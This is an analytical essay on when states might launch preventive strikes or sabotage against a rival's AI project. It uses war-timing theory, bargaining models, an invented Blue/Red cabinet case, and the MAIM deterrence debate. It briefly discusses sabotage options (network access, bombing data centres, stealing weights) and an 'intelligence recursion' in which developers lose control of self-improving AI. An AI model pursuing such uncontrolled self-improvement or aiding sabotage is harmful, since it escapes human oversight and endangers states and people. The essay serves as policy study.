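# Windows of opportunity and vulnerability in timing strikes on rival AI projects

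## What it means for a chance to strike to close

States sometimes attack a rival to stop it from growing stronger, and scholars of war have long studied the timing of such attacks. In the mid-2020s strategists began to apply these ideas to artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that a government which expects a rival to build an AI system that would let it dominate others may conclude that it can stop the project now but not later. That conclusion depends on forecasts of both the rival's AI and the government's own ability to interfere with it, and either forecast can be wrong.

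In an invented case, two rival countries, Blue and Red, both have large AI industries. In January Blue's intelligence service reports that a company in Red may be nine months from building an AI system that can do nearly all the work of the company's own researchers. The service expects to know more in June, when the company's next big training run ends. That same week the head of Blue's cyber agency tells the cabinet that the agency has had access to the company's networks for two years but will probably lose it by May, because the company is replacing the equipment on which the access depends. The cabinet can act now on a forecast, or wait until June for better evidence, when it may no longer have the means to act.

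### Windows, and who has them

The usual terms for such a situation come from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999). He defines a window as a period in which a state's strength relative to a rival is falling or about to fall. It is a window of opportunity if the state is losing a chance to attack with good prospects, and a window of vulnerability if its exposure to the rival is growing. In his usage, both belong to the declining state, and a state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness has both at once. Blue is close to that position because its chance to disrupt the company is fading and it expects to face a much stronger rival from October.

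The two terms can describe the same event from opposite sides. Van Evera notes that in 1914 Germany could mobilise its army a month faster than Russia, which gave German generals a few weeks of superiority to use or lose. Those weeks were a window of opportunity for Germany and a window of vulnerability for Russia, in the broader sense of a time when a state is exposed to a rival that has grown stronger. Similarly, Blue's secret access gave it an opportunity and left Red's company exposed, though nobody in Red knew it.

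German generals also saw a longer window of about three years in 1914, because Russia planned to enlarge its army by 1917. An AI rivalry can include both long and short windows. One country may pull ahead slowly as it accumulates computing power, while a particular means of attack can be lost in an afternoon when a technician replaces a router.

Every window results from a power shift, a change over time in what each side could expect to gain by fighting. Van Evera argues that power shifts do harm even when they don't lead to war, because the declining state hurries its diplomacy and takes more risks. It also places less value on any agreement it is offered, because the rising state cannot commit to not exploiting its future strength (theorists call this the commitment problem).

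An attack made because of a power shift is preventive. It aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. A preemptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to strike. Japan's case for war in 1941 was preventive. In September of that year, Admiral Osami Nagano, the naval chief of staff, argued that "we are getting weaker. By contrast, the enemy is getting stronger." Van Evera's lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, give Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example of preemption. Israeli officials feared an imminent Arab attack and thought that whoever struck first would gain a great deal. An attack can have both motives, and Van Evera's book also lists the 1967 war as preventive because the Arab armies gathering on Israel's borders would have doubled Arab strength over time.

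When striking first brings an advantage, both sides have reason to hurry, whereas a power shift gives only the declining side reason to hurry, since the rising side would rather avoid conflict until the shift is over. If Blue attacked in February, the attack would be preventive, because Red is training a model and isn't preparing a strike. But if Red learned what Blue's cabinet was discussing and prepared to strike first, Blue might attack to forestall that strike. Blue's motive could therefore change from preventive to preemptive within a week.

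Van Evera is sceptical about most windows. In his lecture notes he calls them "common in perception, rare in reality" and quotes Bismarck's view that to wage preventive war is usually to "commit suicide from fear of death". He also observes that a successful surprise tends to do the attacker more political harm than military good, as Pearl Harbor did. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of windows or false beliefs in them. This is evidence that the belief is dangerous, but weaker evidence of how often it leads to an attack, because a list of wars leaves out governments that saw a window closing and did not attack. His cases do include one such government, the United States in the early 1950s, which adopted more belligerent diplomacy but did not launch a preventive war.

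### What an attacker would be attacking

The kind of AI project that worries Blue needs a very large number of specialised chips, data centres to house, power and cool them, and staff who know how to use them. To train a model, engineers run the chips for weeks or months while software adjusts an enormous set of numbers called the model weights. The weights are the trained model, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. During training, the engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, from which they can resume if something breaks.

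Some of these parts are harder to replace than others. A ruined data centre takes a long time to rebuild, and its chips come from a supply chain that runs largely through Taiwan. The weights are a file that a company can copy to several places, so that if it loses one building, it loses computing power but not the model. Much of the know-how is in the heads of the staff.

Sabotage, in this debate, means any deliberate disabling of an AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a range from covert operations that degrade a training run, through cyberattacks, to physical strikes on data centres. It proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage, a scheme it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each kind of sabotage has its own window. Covert interference depends on access to networks, which can be lost without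 warning, while bombing depends on knowing where the data centres are, which changes only as fast as new ones can be built. So when Blue's cyber chief says that "our means" are fading, the cabinet ought to ask which means, since Blue may lose the covert option and still be able to bomb. A government may even use the covert option early because it dreads being left with only the violent one.

Theft differs from a strike because it leaves the project running. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer advanced AI if China gets it first. A state that has missed its chance to stop a project may still be able to copy the result, so it has less to lose by waiting.

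### Three clocks

Whether Blue should act before May depends on how soon Red's AI becomes dangerous, how fast Blue's means of attack lose effectiveness, and how fast evidence about the project comes in. It helps to treat these as separate processes that move at different speeds.

Forecasts of the danger usually refer to either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which is far better than people at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that the gap between the two might be short because AI that helps with AI research yields better AI, which helps more, in a cycle that could run quickly. A government like Blue's fears that this cycle would end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder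 impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

The chance to strike may stay open after a rival reaches AGI. CNAS argues that the state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. Nuclear weapons make the closing date even harder to forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between AI-made weapons that would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence in place and a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn it. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues survey fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right and Blue has a nuclear arsenal, October is the wrong date for the cabinet to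 fix on, because Red could not simply dictate to Blue then, even though Blue would be weaker in many ways.

Blue gradually loses its means to strike as Red's company renews its equipment, spreads its work over more sites and protects them better. Israeli officials feared that a similar process would bring Iran's nuclear sites into a "zone of immunity". Strategists also speak of a point of futility, after which an attack would no longer stop a project or delay it usefully. This point can come while the attacker's weapons still work. For example, Blue might be able to destroy every data centre the company owns but achieve little because the weights are already running somewhere else.

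A chance to strike can also reopen, since attackers improve too. In July 2026 the AI security institutes of Britain and the United States tested how well Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, could attack a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is a poor guide to an attack on a well-guarded laboratory. But it suggests that a state with stronger models may find new ways in as it loses old ones. The state with weaker models has more reason to think that its chances will only get worse.

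Evidence is the hardest of the three to obtain quickly. Satellites could count missile silos, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues point out, is not easily counted, and measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. CNAS warns that AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. If so, no single day would mark its arrival, and a government waiting for proof might still be waiting after it had arrived. Red also has a motive to mislead. Van Evera predicts that the rising state will try to lull the declining one, because delay favors the rising state.

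Taking the clocks together, a rough rule is that Blue must decide by whichever comes first, the loss of its means to strike (May) or the arrival of the danger (October). Waiting until then loses Blue little, and is wise if good evidence will arrive first. Blue faces a dilemma only because the evidence arrives in June, a month too late. If the training run ended in March, the cabinet could wait for the result before deciding. It could also wait for the June result if the cyber agency's access were good until December, even though the forecast about Red's AI would be just as alarming. Alarm about a rival's progress is therefore not enough to show that a window is closing, because the means to strike must also be due to run out before the evidence arrives.

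In practice, each date is uncertain, and the evidence in June might be inconclusive. Trying to change one date can also change another. If Blue's agency searches the company's networks harder for proof, it risks exposing the access it hopes to use. If Blue threatens Red to buy time, Red may disperse the project sooner.

### The American lead in late 2026

The best public estimates put the United States roughly seven to nine months ahead of China. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, lagged by about eight months. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. AI now does much of the work of building AI. Rendall and colleagues call the role of coding agents in AI engineering "crucial" and say it may be the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle.

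The gap may have grown since the spring. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), cites an index on which the top American model scores 65 and the top Chinese one 47. He suspects that AI's contribution to its own improvement partly explains the American lead. But the index's makers changed their tests at the end of October, and the same Chinese model fell from fourth place in the world to twelfth. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they give more weight to long and difficult work. He may well be right, but a government would still be unwise to conclude from a change in the tests that the balance of power has shifted.

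Other measures give a different impression of the gap. Stanford's AI Index showed the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to MeriTalk. That need not contradict a lag of eight months, since a small difference in score can take a long time to make up. But a minister who saw only one of these figures would judge the urgency very differently from a minister who saw only the other. All of these figures also describe models that outsiders can test. Public rankings miss the systems that companies keep to themselves, which are the ones a worried rival most wants to know about.

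The lag can also change. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Washington could therefore widen the gap by cutting off those flows. Its purpose might be purely defensive, but to Beijing the policy would look like a power shift under way, with China on the losing side.

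On these numbers, China is in Blue's position and might see its chance fading. Yet CNAS recommends that American officials run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The United States has its own fears, because its eight-month lead is short and a secret project could erase it. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. If American officials missed that difference, they would expect the danger too early.

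## Formal models of striking now, waiting or making a deal

An attack would badly harm both Blue and Red, even if one fared better than the other. If their governments could foresee roughly how a conflict would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Theorists of war therefore begin by asking why rational states ever fail to reach such a deal.

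Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) found two explanations plausible for why states fight instead of making a deal. States may misrepresent their strength or resolve, because a successful bluff wins concessions. Or a commitment problem may prevent a deal that both sides prefer to war, even when neither side has secrets. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

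### Why the rising state's promise fails

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states dispute something that yields benefits worth 1 every year, such as a territory or influence over a region. Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts or fights. If they fight, the winner takes all the benefits from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability p this year and p′ in any later year. War causes it a one-time loss of c. It values next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's (d is the discount factor).

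A stake that yields 1 a year for ever is then worth 1/(1 − d) in total, so fighting now is worth p/(1 − d) − c. If the declining state holds back, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state will offer it only just enough to prevent a war. That amount equals what the declining state could expect from fighting at the new, worse odds, or nothing if such a war would not be worth fighting. The declining state therefore strikes if

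p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d · max(0, p′/(1 − d) − c)

Suppose d is 0.9, p is 0.7 and c is 2. The stake is then worth 10 in total, and striking now is worth 7 − 2 = 5. If the state's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 next year, a war then would be worth 3 − 2 = 1, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the state strikes. If its chance will fall only to 0.65, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, and it waits. The state strikes if its chance will fall below about 0.64, so in this example a drop of six percentage points is enough to cause a war, even though fighting reduces the attacker's payoff by a fifth of the stake's total value.

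Both sides would do better than war if the declining state received slightly more than half the stake every year. It would gain more than the 5 it expects from war, and the rising state would keep nearly 5, compared with at most 3 from fighting now. But both governments know that next year the rising state could cut the other's share to a tenth without provoking a war. The declining state therefore can't rely on a promise to keep giving it half, even if the leaders who make the promise are sincere.

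Fearon emphasises that the declining state can strike without expecting an attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the oil trade would have had leverage over American policy. Likewise, Blue's cabinet could be sure that Red will never attack and still want to stop Red's company. Blue's motive to strike also depends on its own inability to commit. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to bigger demands, its bargaining position would not collapse in October, and it would not need to strike before then.

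The prospect of nuclear retaliation raises c. In the example where the state's chance falls to 0.3, a later war is not worth fighting once c exceeds 3, so waiting is worth only the 1 the state gets this year. It still strikes now if 7 − c is greater than 1. Once c exceeds 6, it waits, even though it expects to lose everything in dispute. A single nuclear weapon on a large city would do more harm than most of the things states quarrel over are worth, which is a strong reason not to strike a nuclear power.

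That conclusion depends on the assumption that the worst possible result of waiting is losing the disputed stake. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would consider the loss much greater. If it valued that outcome at −10 instead of 0, it would strike at any cost below 15. Nuclear weapons are therefore less effective at deterring a state that fears for its existence than one that fears only a bad bargain.

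The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, meaning what the two sides save by not fighting. The rising state can give up everything today, but for tomorrow it can credibly promise only what it could not then win by force. If today's concession and tomorrow's promise together are worth less than what the declining state can win by fighting now, no offer will prevent war. In the example, a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 in one year leads to war. If the same fall came at five points a year, the rising state could keep the peace with concessions each year, although it would have to give up 95% of the stake in the first year. A rival whose AI speeds up its own improvement is alarming partly because it might leave no time for such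 concessions.

The result also depends on which state has more bargaining power after the shift. In Fearon's version the rising state makes the demands and keeps the whole gain from avoiding a war, while in Powell's the declining state makes the offers. If we apply Powell's version to the example of the sudden fall, with a war reducing each side's payoff by 2, the declining state can keep a share worth 5 after the shift instead of 1. Waiting is then worth 5.5, and the declining state doesn't strike. If Blue makes some machine or material that Red's industry will still need in October, Blue's position is closer to the declining state's in Powell's version, and it can be more patient.

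In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and people. He observes that such models stop applying when one side is much stronger, because that side would lose so little by fighting. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have almost no losses to avoid by making a deal.

A preemptive attack can also come from a commitment problem. Fearon compares the situation to one between two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If the gain from striking first exceeds the combined costs of war, no agreement can last without someone to enforce it. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars on its own, since the leaders of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks preventive motives matter more, and cites the historian A. J. P.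 Taylor's view that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the most direct application to AI. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. The United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Adding AI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or the spread of the technology.

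In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual sabotage follows from the payoffs. If the harm from reprisals outweighed the gains from sabotage, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Root's opening game also does not model time, so it gives a reason to sabotage but no reason to do so at one time rather than another.

### When the project may not be real

In the models so far, both states know that a power shift is coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid power shifts result from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rivals can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a fait accompli. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even when the state has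 not invested.

AI projects share features of the two cases. Anyone with satellite images can see a large data centre, but its outside looks much the same whether the company is training a shopping assistant or a system that can do its researchers' work. Red also cannot prove that it isn't training such a system by leaving the data centre unbuilt, because its companies need the computing power for ordinary business.

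Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model such a rivalry over time, with one state investing in a nuclear programme and the other seeing its progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the watching state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. The programme advances, and the watcher finds out, at random times, so the result may be a bomb that surprises everyone, a crisis over suspected progress, or a war against a programme that was nowhere near success.

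The online appendix to their article shows how suspicion can grow when there is no news. Bas and Coe divide the programme into two stages and let the watcher learn only occasionally which stage it has reached. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each year a first-stage programme has a 20% chance of reaching the second stage, and a second-stage programme has a 10% chance of producing a weapon. If the watcher knows that the programme is at the first stage and then hears nothing, it should put the chance that the programme has advanced at 18% after one year, 32% after two and 52% after four. This rising estimate may eventually lead the watcher to attack, even without new information.

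Suspicion levels off if the second stage usually takes less time than the first. With the two chances reversed, at 10% and 20%, it never rises above 44%. An advanced programme would probably have finished by now, and Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns of a finished weapon at once. That assumption suits a weapon that states usually test, but an AI company could finish its system and use it in private for months, so the lack of an announcement could not reassure Blue.

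A bigger difference between the model's watcher and Blue is how much each loses by waiting. The watcher's prospects in a war stay the same until the rival has the bomb, so it loses little by waiting until the last moment. Blue expects to lose its access to the company's networks in May, five months before the danger arrives. That access may also be its best source of evidence. After May, Blue could grow more suspicious simply because time was passing, while having fewer ways to check the suspicion or act on it.

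Bas and Coe also warn that policies meant to slow a nuclear programme or monitor it more closely may encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that a state with good information can let a rival's programme run longer before attacking, which makes starting one less dangerous. If the same holds for AI, better monitoring would reduce mistaken strikes but might embolden the state being monitored.

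### An invented choice for Blue's cabinet

The numbers in this example of Blue's decision are invented. Blue loses 100 if Red's project is real and succeeds. Blue loses 20 if it strikes, whether or not the project is real, and a strike now has an 80% chance of stopping a real project. Blue's cabinet thinks there is a 30% chance that the project is real. If it waits one period, it will learn whether the project is real, but by then a strike may be less likely to work.

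Striking now has an expected loss of 26. The strike itself accounts for 20, and the 6% chance (0.3 × 0.2) that the project is real and survives adds another 6. If the cabinet waits, it loses nothing in the 70% of cases where the alarm was false and strikes late in the other 30%. If a late strike works half the time, the expected loss in those cases is 20 plus 50, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 70 = 21. Waiting is better, even though the chance of a successful strike falls from 80% to 50%. Striking now is better only if a late strike would work less than about a third of the time.

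The answer changes quickly with the cabinet's belief:

| Chance that the project is real | Striking now is better if a late strike would work less often than |
|---|---|
| 20% | never better |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% |

If the cabinet's belief is below one quarter, it does better to accept the risk than to strike now, even if the chance to strike is about to vanish completely. At a belief of 20%, for instance, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20, while a strike brings a loss of 20 before counting the possibility that it fails. A cabinet that is certain has nothing to learn by waiting and should strike as soon as its chances of success begin to fall.

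Waiting is more attractive if Blue has other means of attack. Suppose that Blue loses its cyber access but could still bomb the data centres in June, with the same 80% chance of success and a loss of 50 from the attack itself instead of 20. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (50 + 20) = 21, still less than the 26 from striking in February. Bombing is a much worse way to stop a project, but Blue would need to bomb only if the project proved real. On these figures, Blue would be mistaken to strike in February to avoid the risk of having to bomb in June.

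In the earlier case where a late strike works half the time, the June report may turn out to be uninformative. The cabinet's belief would then stay at 0.3, and its best option would be to do nothing and accept an expected loss of 30. Striking early would have been better. Waiting is therefore the right choice only if the June report has at least a 44% chance of settling whether the project is real. Blue's intelligence service should tell the cabinet how likely the June evidence is to be decisive, as well as how likely the project is to be real.

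### Unitary states, known odds and wars that settle things

These calculations treat each country as a single decision-maker. Powell describes a different route to war, which exists only because countries are not unitary: factions within a country cannot trust one another to share the benefits of peace. In Blue, the head of the cyber agency might press for an early strike because her agency's standing depends on access it is about to lose. In Red, the government may not control the company that builds the AI, and Blue may overlook the difference between the two. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research which found that Chinese military researchers regularly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI company, as an extension of American state power.

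The models of preventive war also assume that both sides know the odds, but in many historical cases they did not. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon explains that the Japanese could not simply correct the Russians, because the Russians had no reason to believe them and because revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Blue has the same problem. It might persuade Red to negotiate by proving that it can disrupt the company's training run, but Red's engineers would learn from the proof which equipment to replace first.

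Better information does not always calm a crisis. Powell points to Britain in the late 1930s, which was unsure at first how much Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became convinced that it could not satisfy him, and war became more likely. The June evidence could affect Blue's cabinet in the same way. It would help Blue avoid a needless attack, but if it showed that an attack was justified, it would also remove the doubt that might have held the cabinet back.

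In Fearon's model, the winner of a war gets its way for ever. This assumption is the hardest to accept in the case of AI. A successful strike on an AI project might only delay it, since the know-how and the model weights could survive. If a successful strike prevents only half of Blue's loss of 100, the cabinet needs to be at least 50% sure that the project is real for a strike now to beat doing nothing, compared with 25% before. Powell also discusses states that attack because maintaining their defences indefinitely would cost more than eliminating the threat. This reasoning is also weaker if the threat returns and the attacker has to strike again.

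Even with good estimates of all these quantities, no one could predict a particular war. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual case to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The models can identify the circumstances in which a strike would make sense, but not how common those circumstances are. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

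### Deals that could hold

If a rising state cannot bind itself to a deal, it can instead limit its own power. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of the sources of its new power, since this may prevent an attack. European states once did something similar when they allowed their rivals "compensation" for territory they had gained. In an AI rivalry, the leader might share its models or sell more chips to the other side. Few leaders would want to do this, because the rival could use them to overtake the leader.

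A deal to stop the project is another possibility. In separate work on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that such deals are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes that it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat behind it is immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one. In February, then, Red has good reason to hold out for better terms. By September, Blue may have lost the means to carry out its threat. Red would then have nothing to fear from refusing, so a closing window can rule out a late deal as well as a late strike.

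The remaining option is for the rising state to keep its advantage and convince others that it will not abuse it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this, through a strategy they call restraint, if it were on course for a decisive strategic advantage. America would have to convince other countries that it would not use its AI to threaten their survival, though it would remain free to outgrow them. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest because a preventive war with a major power would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

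Such a promise is hard to believe because the gains from breaking it could dwarf any penalty that looks large today, and because intentions can change as new leaders take office or the old ones discover what they can do with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest express the second problem as a rule. Even a rival that believes America's intentions are good now will hold off only if the chance of their changing later is no greater than the loss from a preventive war divided by the loss from betrayal. With the figures from Blue's cabinet, 20 and 100, the rival would tolerate a chance of one in five.

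Expensive gestures do little to prove a state's good faith. A state that plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from being left alone in the meantime, so it would make any gesture that a peaceful state would make. A promise is credible only if breaking it brings a penalty greater than the gains from domination. The usual penalty is loss of reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would be enough, since American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary and other countries might no longer be able to.

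They think a deposit is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for ordinary work. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Because the deposit would have no return date, the United States could not wait to get its property back and then attack. But the deposit might be too small to matter to a country that powerful AI had made enormously rich, and such a country might retake the chips by force.

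Some of the measures would aim to make abuse impossible. Developers could build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities or refused to use them. Rivals would then have to verify that the known systems had these limits, that no secret systems existed, and that the permitted systems would not help to invent new weapons or build unrestricted successors. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, though these would have to make up a large part of the arsenal to reassure anyone. Another option is automatic switches that would cut the power to important military data centres if America struck first, but an enemy who could fake the signal of an American attack could use them to turn off America's own computers.

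The measures that need no new technology are more modest. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a system should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert operations. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough but think several together might be. A sceptic in Beijing would still have many reasons to doubt them. Patell and Guest's survey of the law lists three bills since 2014 to strengthen Congress's role in decisions on the use of force, none of which passed, and the Trump administration held that it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

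Restraint is more likely if the rival is unsure of the danger. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is about to gain one, or that America would use it to destroy other states. If it gives each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it puts the chance of disaster at one in eight, below the one in five it would tolerate. Small reassurances could keep its estimate below that threshold. But if new AI systems convince it of the first two, its estimate rises to one in two. America's promises would then have to be much more convincing to bring the estimate back below one in five, just when America would be most tempted to break them.

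Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they acknowledge that adversaries might take the new rules as a sign that such weapons were on the way. They also cite an estimate that hardware able to enforce limits on AI systems could take "several years" to develop. So if Red wanted to reassure Blue before May, it could offer talks, appointments and published rules, but Blue would have to judge them with no way to make them binding.

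## What analysts say about when a state would strike an AI project

A model of preventive war takes the size of the coming power shift as given. Analysts of AI strategy disagree about whether governments would believe such a shift was coming, and about which event in a rival's laboratory would lead them to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang started much of this debate when they proposed MAIM in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later restated the case for it and replied to its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

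### The case for expecting sabotage

A state that alone possessed superintelligence could set AI scientists and engineers to work on weapons, and might field new ones faster than its rivals could counter the old ones. Hendrycks and Khoja care more about this difference in pace than about any single weapon. Falling behind in this way would be worse than most military disadvantages, which are harmful but bearable, because the leading state might eventually defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents and then do as it liked with those rivals.

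Hendrycks and Khoja think that no government would stake its survival on the hope that the state leading in AI would use its power gently. They doubt, for example, that Russia would take comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power against a rival.

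For the weaker state, the project's failure could be just as bad as its success. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect a bid for dominance to go through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. People would supervise very little of this, so the developer might lose control of the resulting systems. A rival would then face either a dominant state or a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Even the developer's allies would have reason to object. The recursion is the step that matters most for timing, because it gives a rival a motive to intervene without waiting to see how it ends.

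Sabotage also has to be possible. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would rather put into research. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads the MAIM argument as also covering strikes on AI projects' energy supply, another target that is hard to hide.

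Hendrycks and Khoja propose that a worried state begin with minor interference to show its displeasure and do more damage if the rival carries on, rather than wait quietly and then bomb. The two sides would discuss which activities were unacceptable and allow each other some means of verification. They would also avoid hardening their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. The scheme only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

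They describe the sabotage as preemptive, although by the usual definitions it is preventive. They would answer that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which makes sabotage a form of self-defence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The label matters for timing because a government that regards a rival's research as an attack already under way has no reason to wait for further provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people see AI research like that today, but expect opinion to change as officials grasp the stakes. If they are right, a strike would be easier to justify to other countries in a few years than it is now, which would give a government that cared about its allies' opinion a reason to wait.

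Rehman and his co-authors also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. David Abecassis makes a similar argument in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if the rival carried on. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods, and it would reveal its intentions if it ignored every warning. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because if the threat often fails to stop a determined rival, the threatening state will often have to decide whether to carry it out.

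### Why the leader may have the stronger motive

MAIM focuses mostly on the fears of a state that is behind, but Burdette and Demelash also examine the leader's motives. Their study, which later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies variables from research on preventive war, including work by Fearon, Debs and Monteiro, and Bas and Coe, to scenarios in which pressure to attack could lead to a war over AGI. They judge war unlikely overall, but find that a state with AGI is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly, when a rival is about to get AGI, than a state without it is to attack to prevent a monopoly.

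In this framework, the likelihood of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, highlights the study's finding that the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think that the change will be rapid and the first state to adopt AGI will keep its lead. A leader who expects AGI to resemble earlier office software has little reason to attack. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, since fully briefing leaders on how powerful AI may become could also make an attack more likely.

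Those beliefs help to explain why the leader could be more dangerous than the laggard. A state that has AGI can find out whether it is decisive, rather than guess as a laggard must. In the invented example of Blue's cabinet, the loss was 100 if the rival's project succeeded and 20 from a strike, and striking was better than doing nothing only if the cabinet put the danger above one quarter. Suppose a laggard sees a 50% chance that AGI would be decisive and a 40% chance that its rival is close to building it. It puts the danger at 20% and does nothing. A leader that had seen that AGI was decisive would doubt only whether its rival was close, so it would put the danger at 40% and strike.

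The leader has less to lose, though, because a rival that gets AGI second would probably only reach a rough balance with it, whereas a laggard fears domination. With a loss of 40 instead of 100, striking is better only if the chance that the rival is close exceeds about 63%, so the leader holds back. But AGI might also reduce the leader's loss from a strike, perhaps by finding a covert way into the rival's networks. If that loss falls from 20 to 10, the threshold drops to about 31%, and the leader strikes after all. The finding therefore depends on whether AGI reduces the loss from a strike by more than it reduces the stakes, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

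A state's decision to strike also depends on how long a monopoly could last. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think that espionage would soon wipe out any advantage. If so, a leader that bombed its rival's data centres would gain little, because the rival could steal what it needed and start again elsewhere. But a leader whose AI was improving itself quickly might stay far ahead of a rival that reached AGI a year later, and could safely ignore it. A leader is most tempted to strike between these extremes, when it expects its monopoly to end soon unless it strikes and to last a long time if it does.

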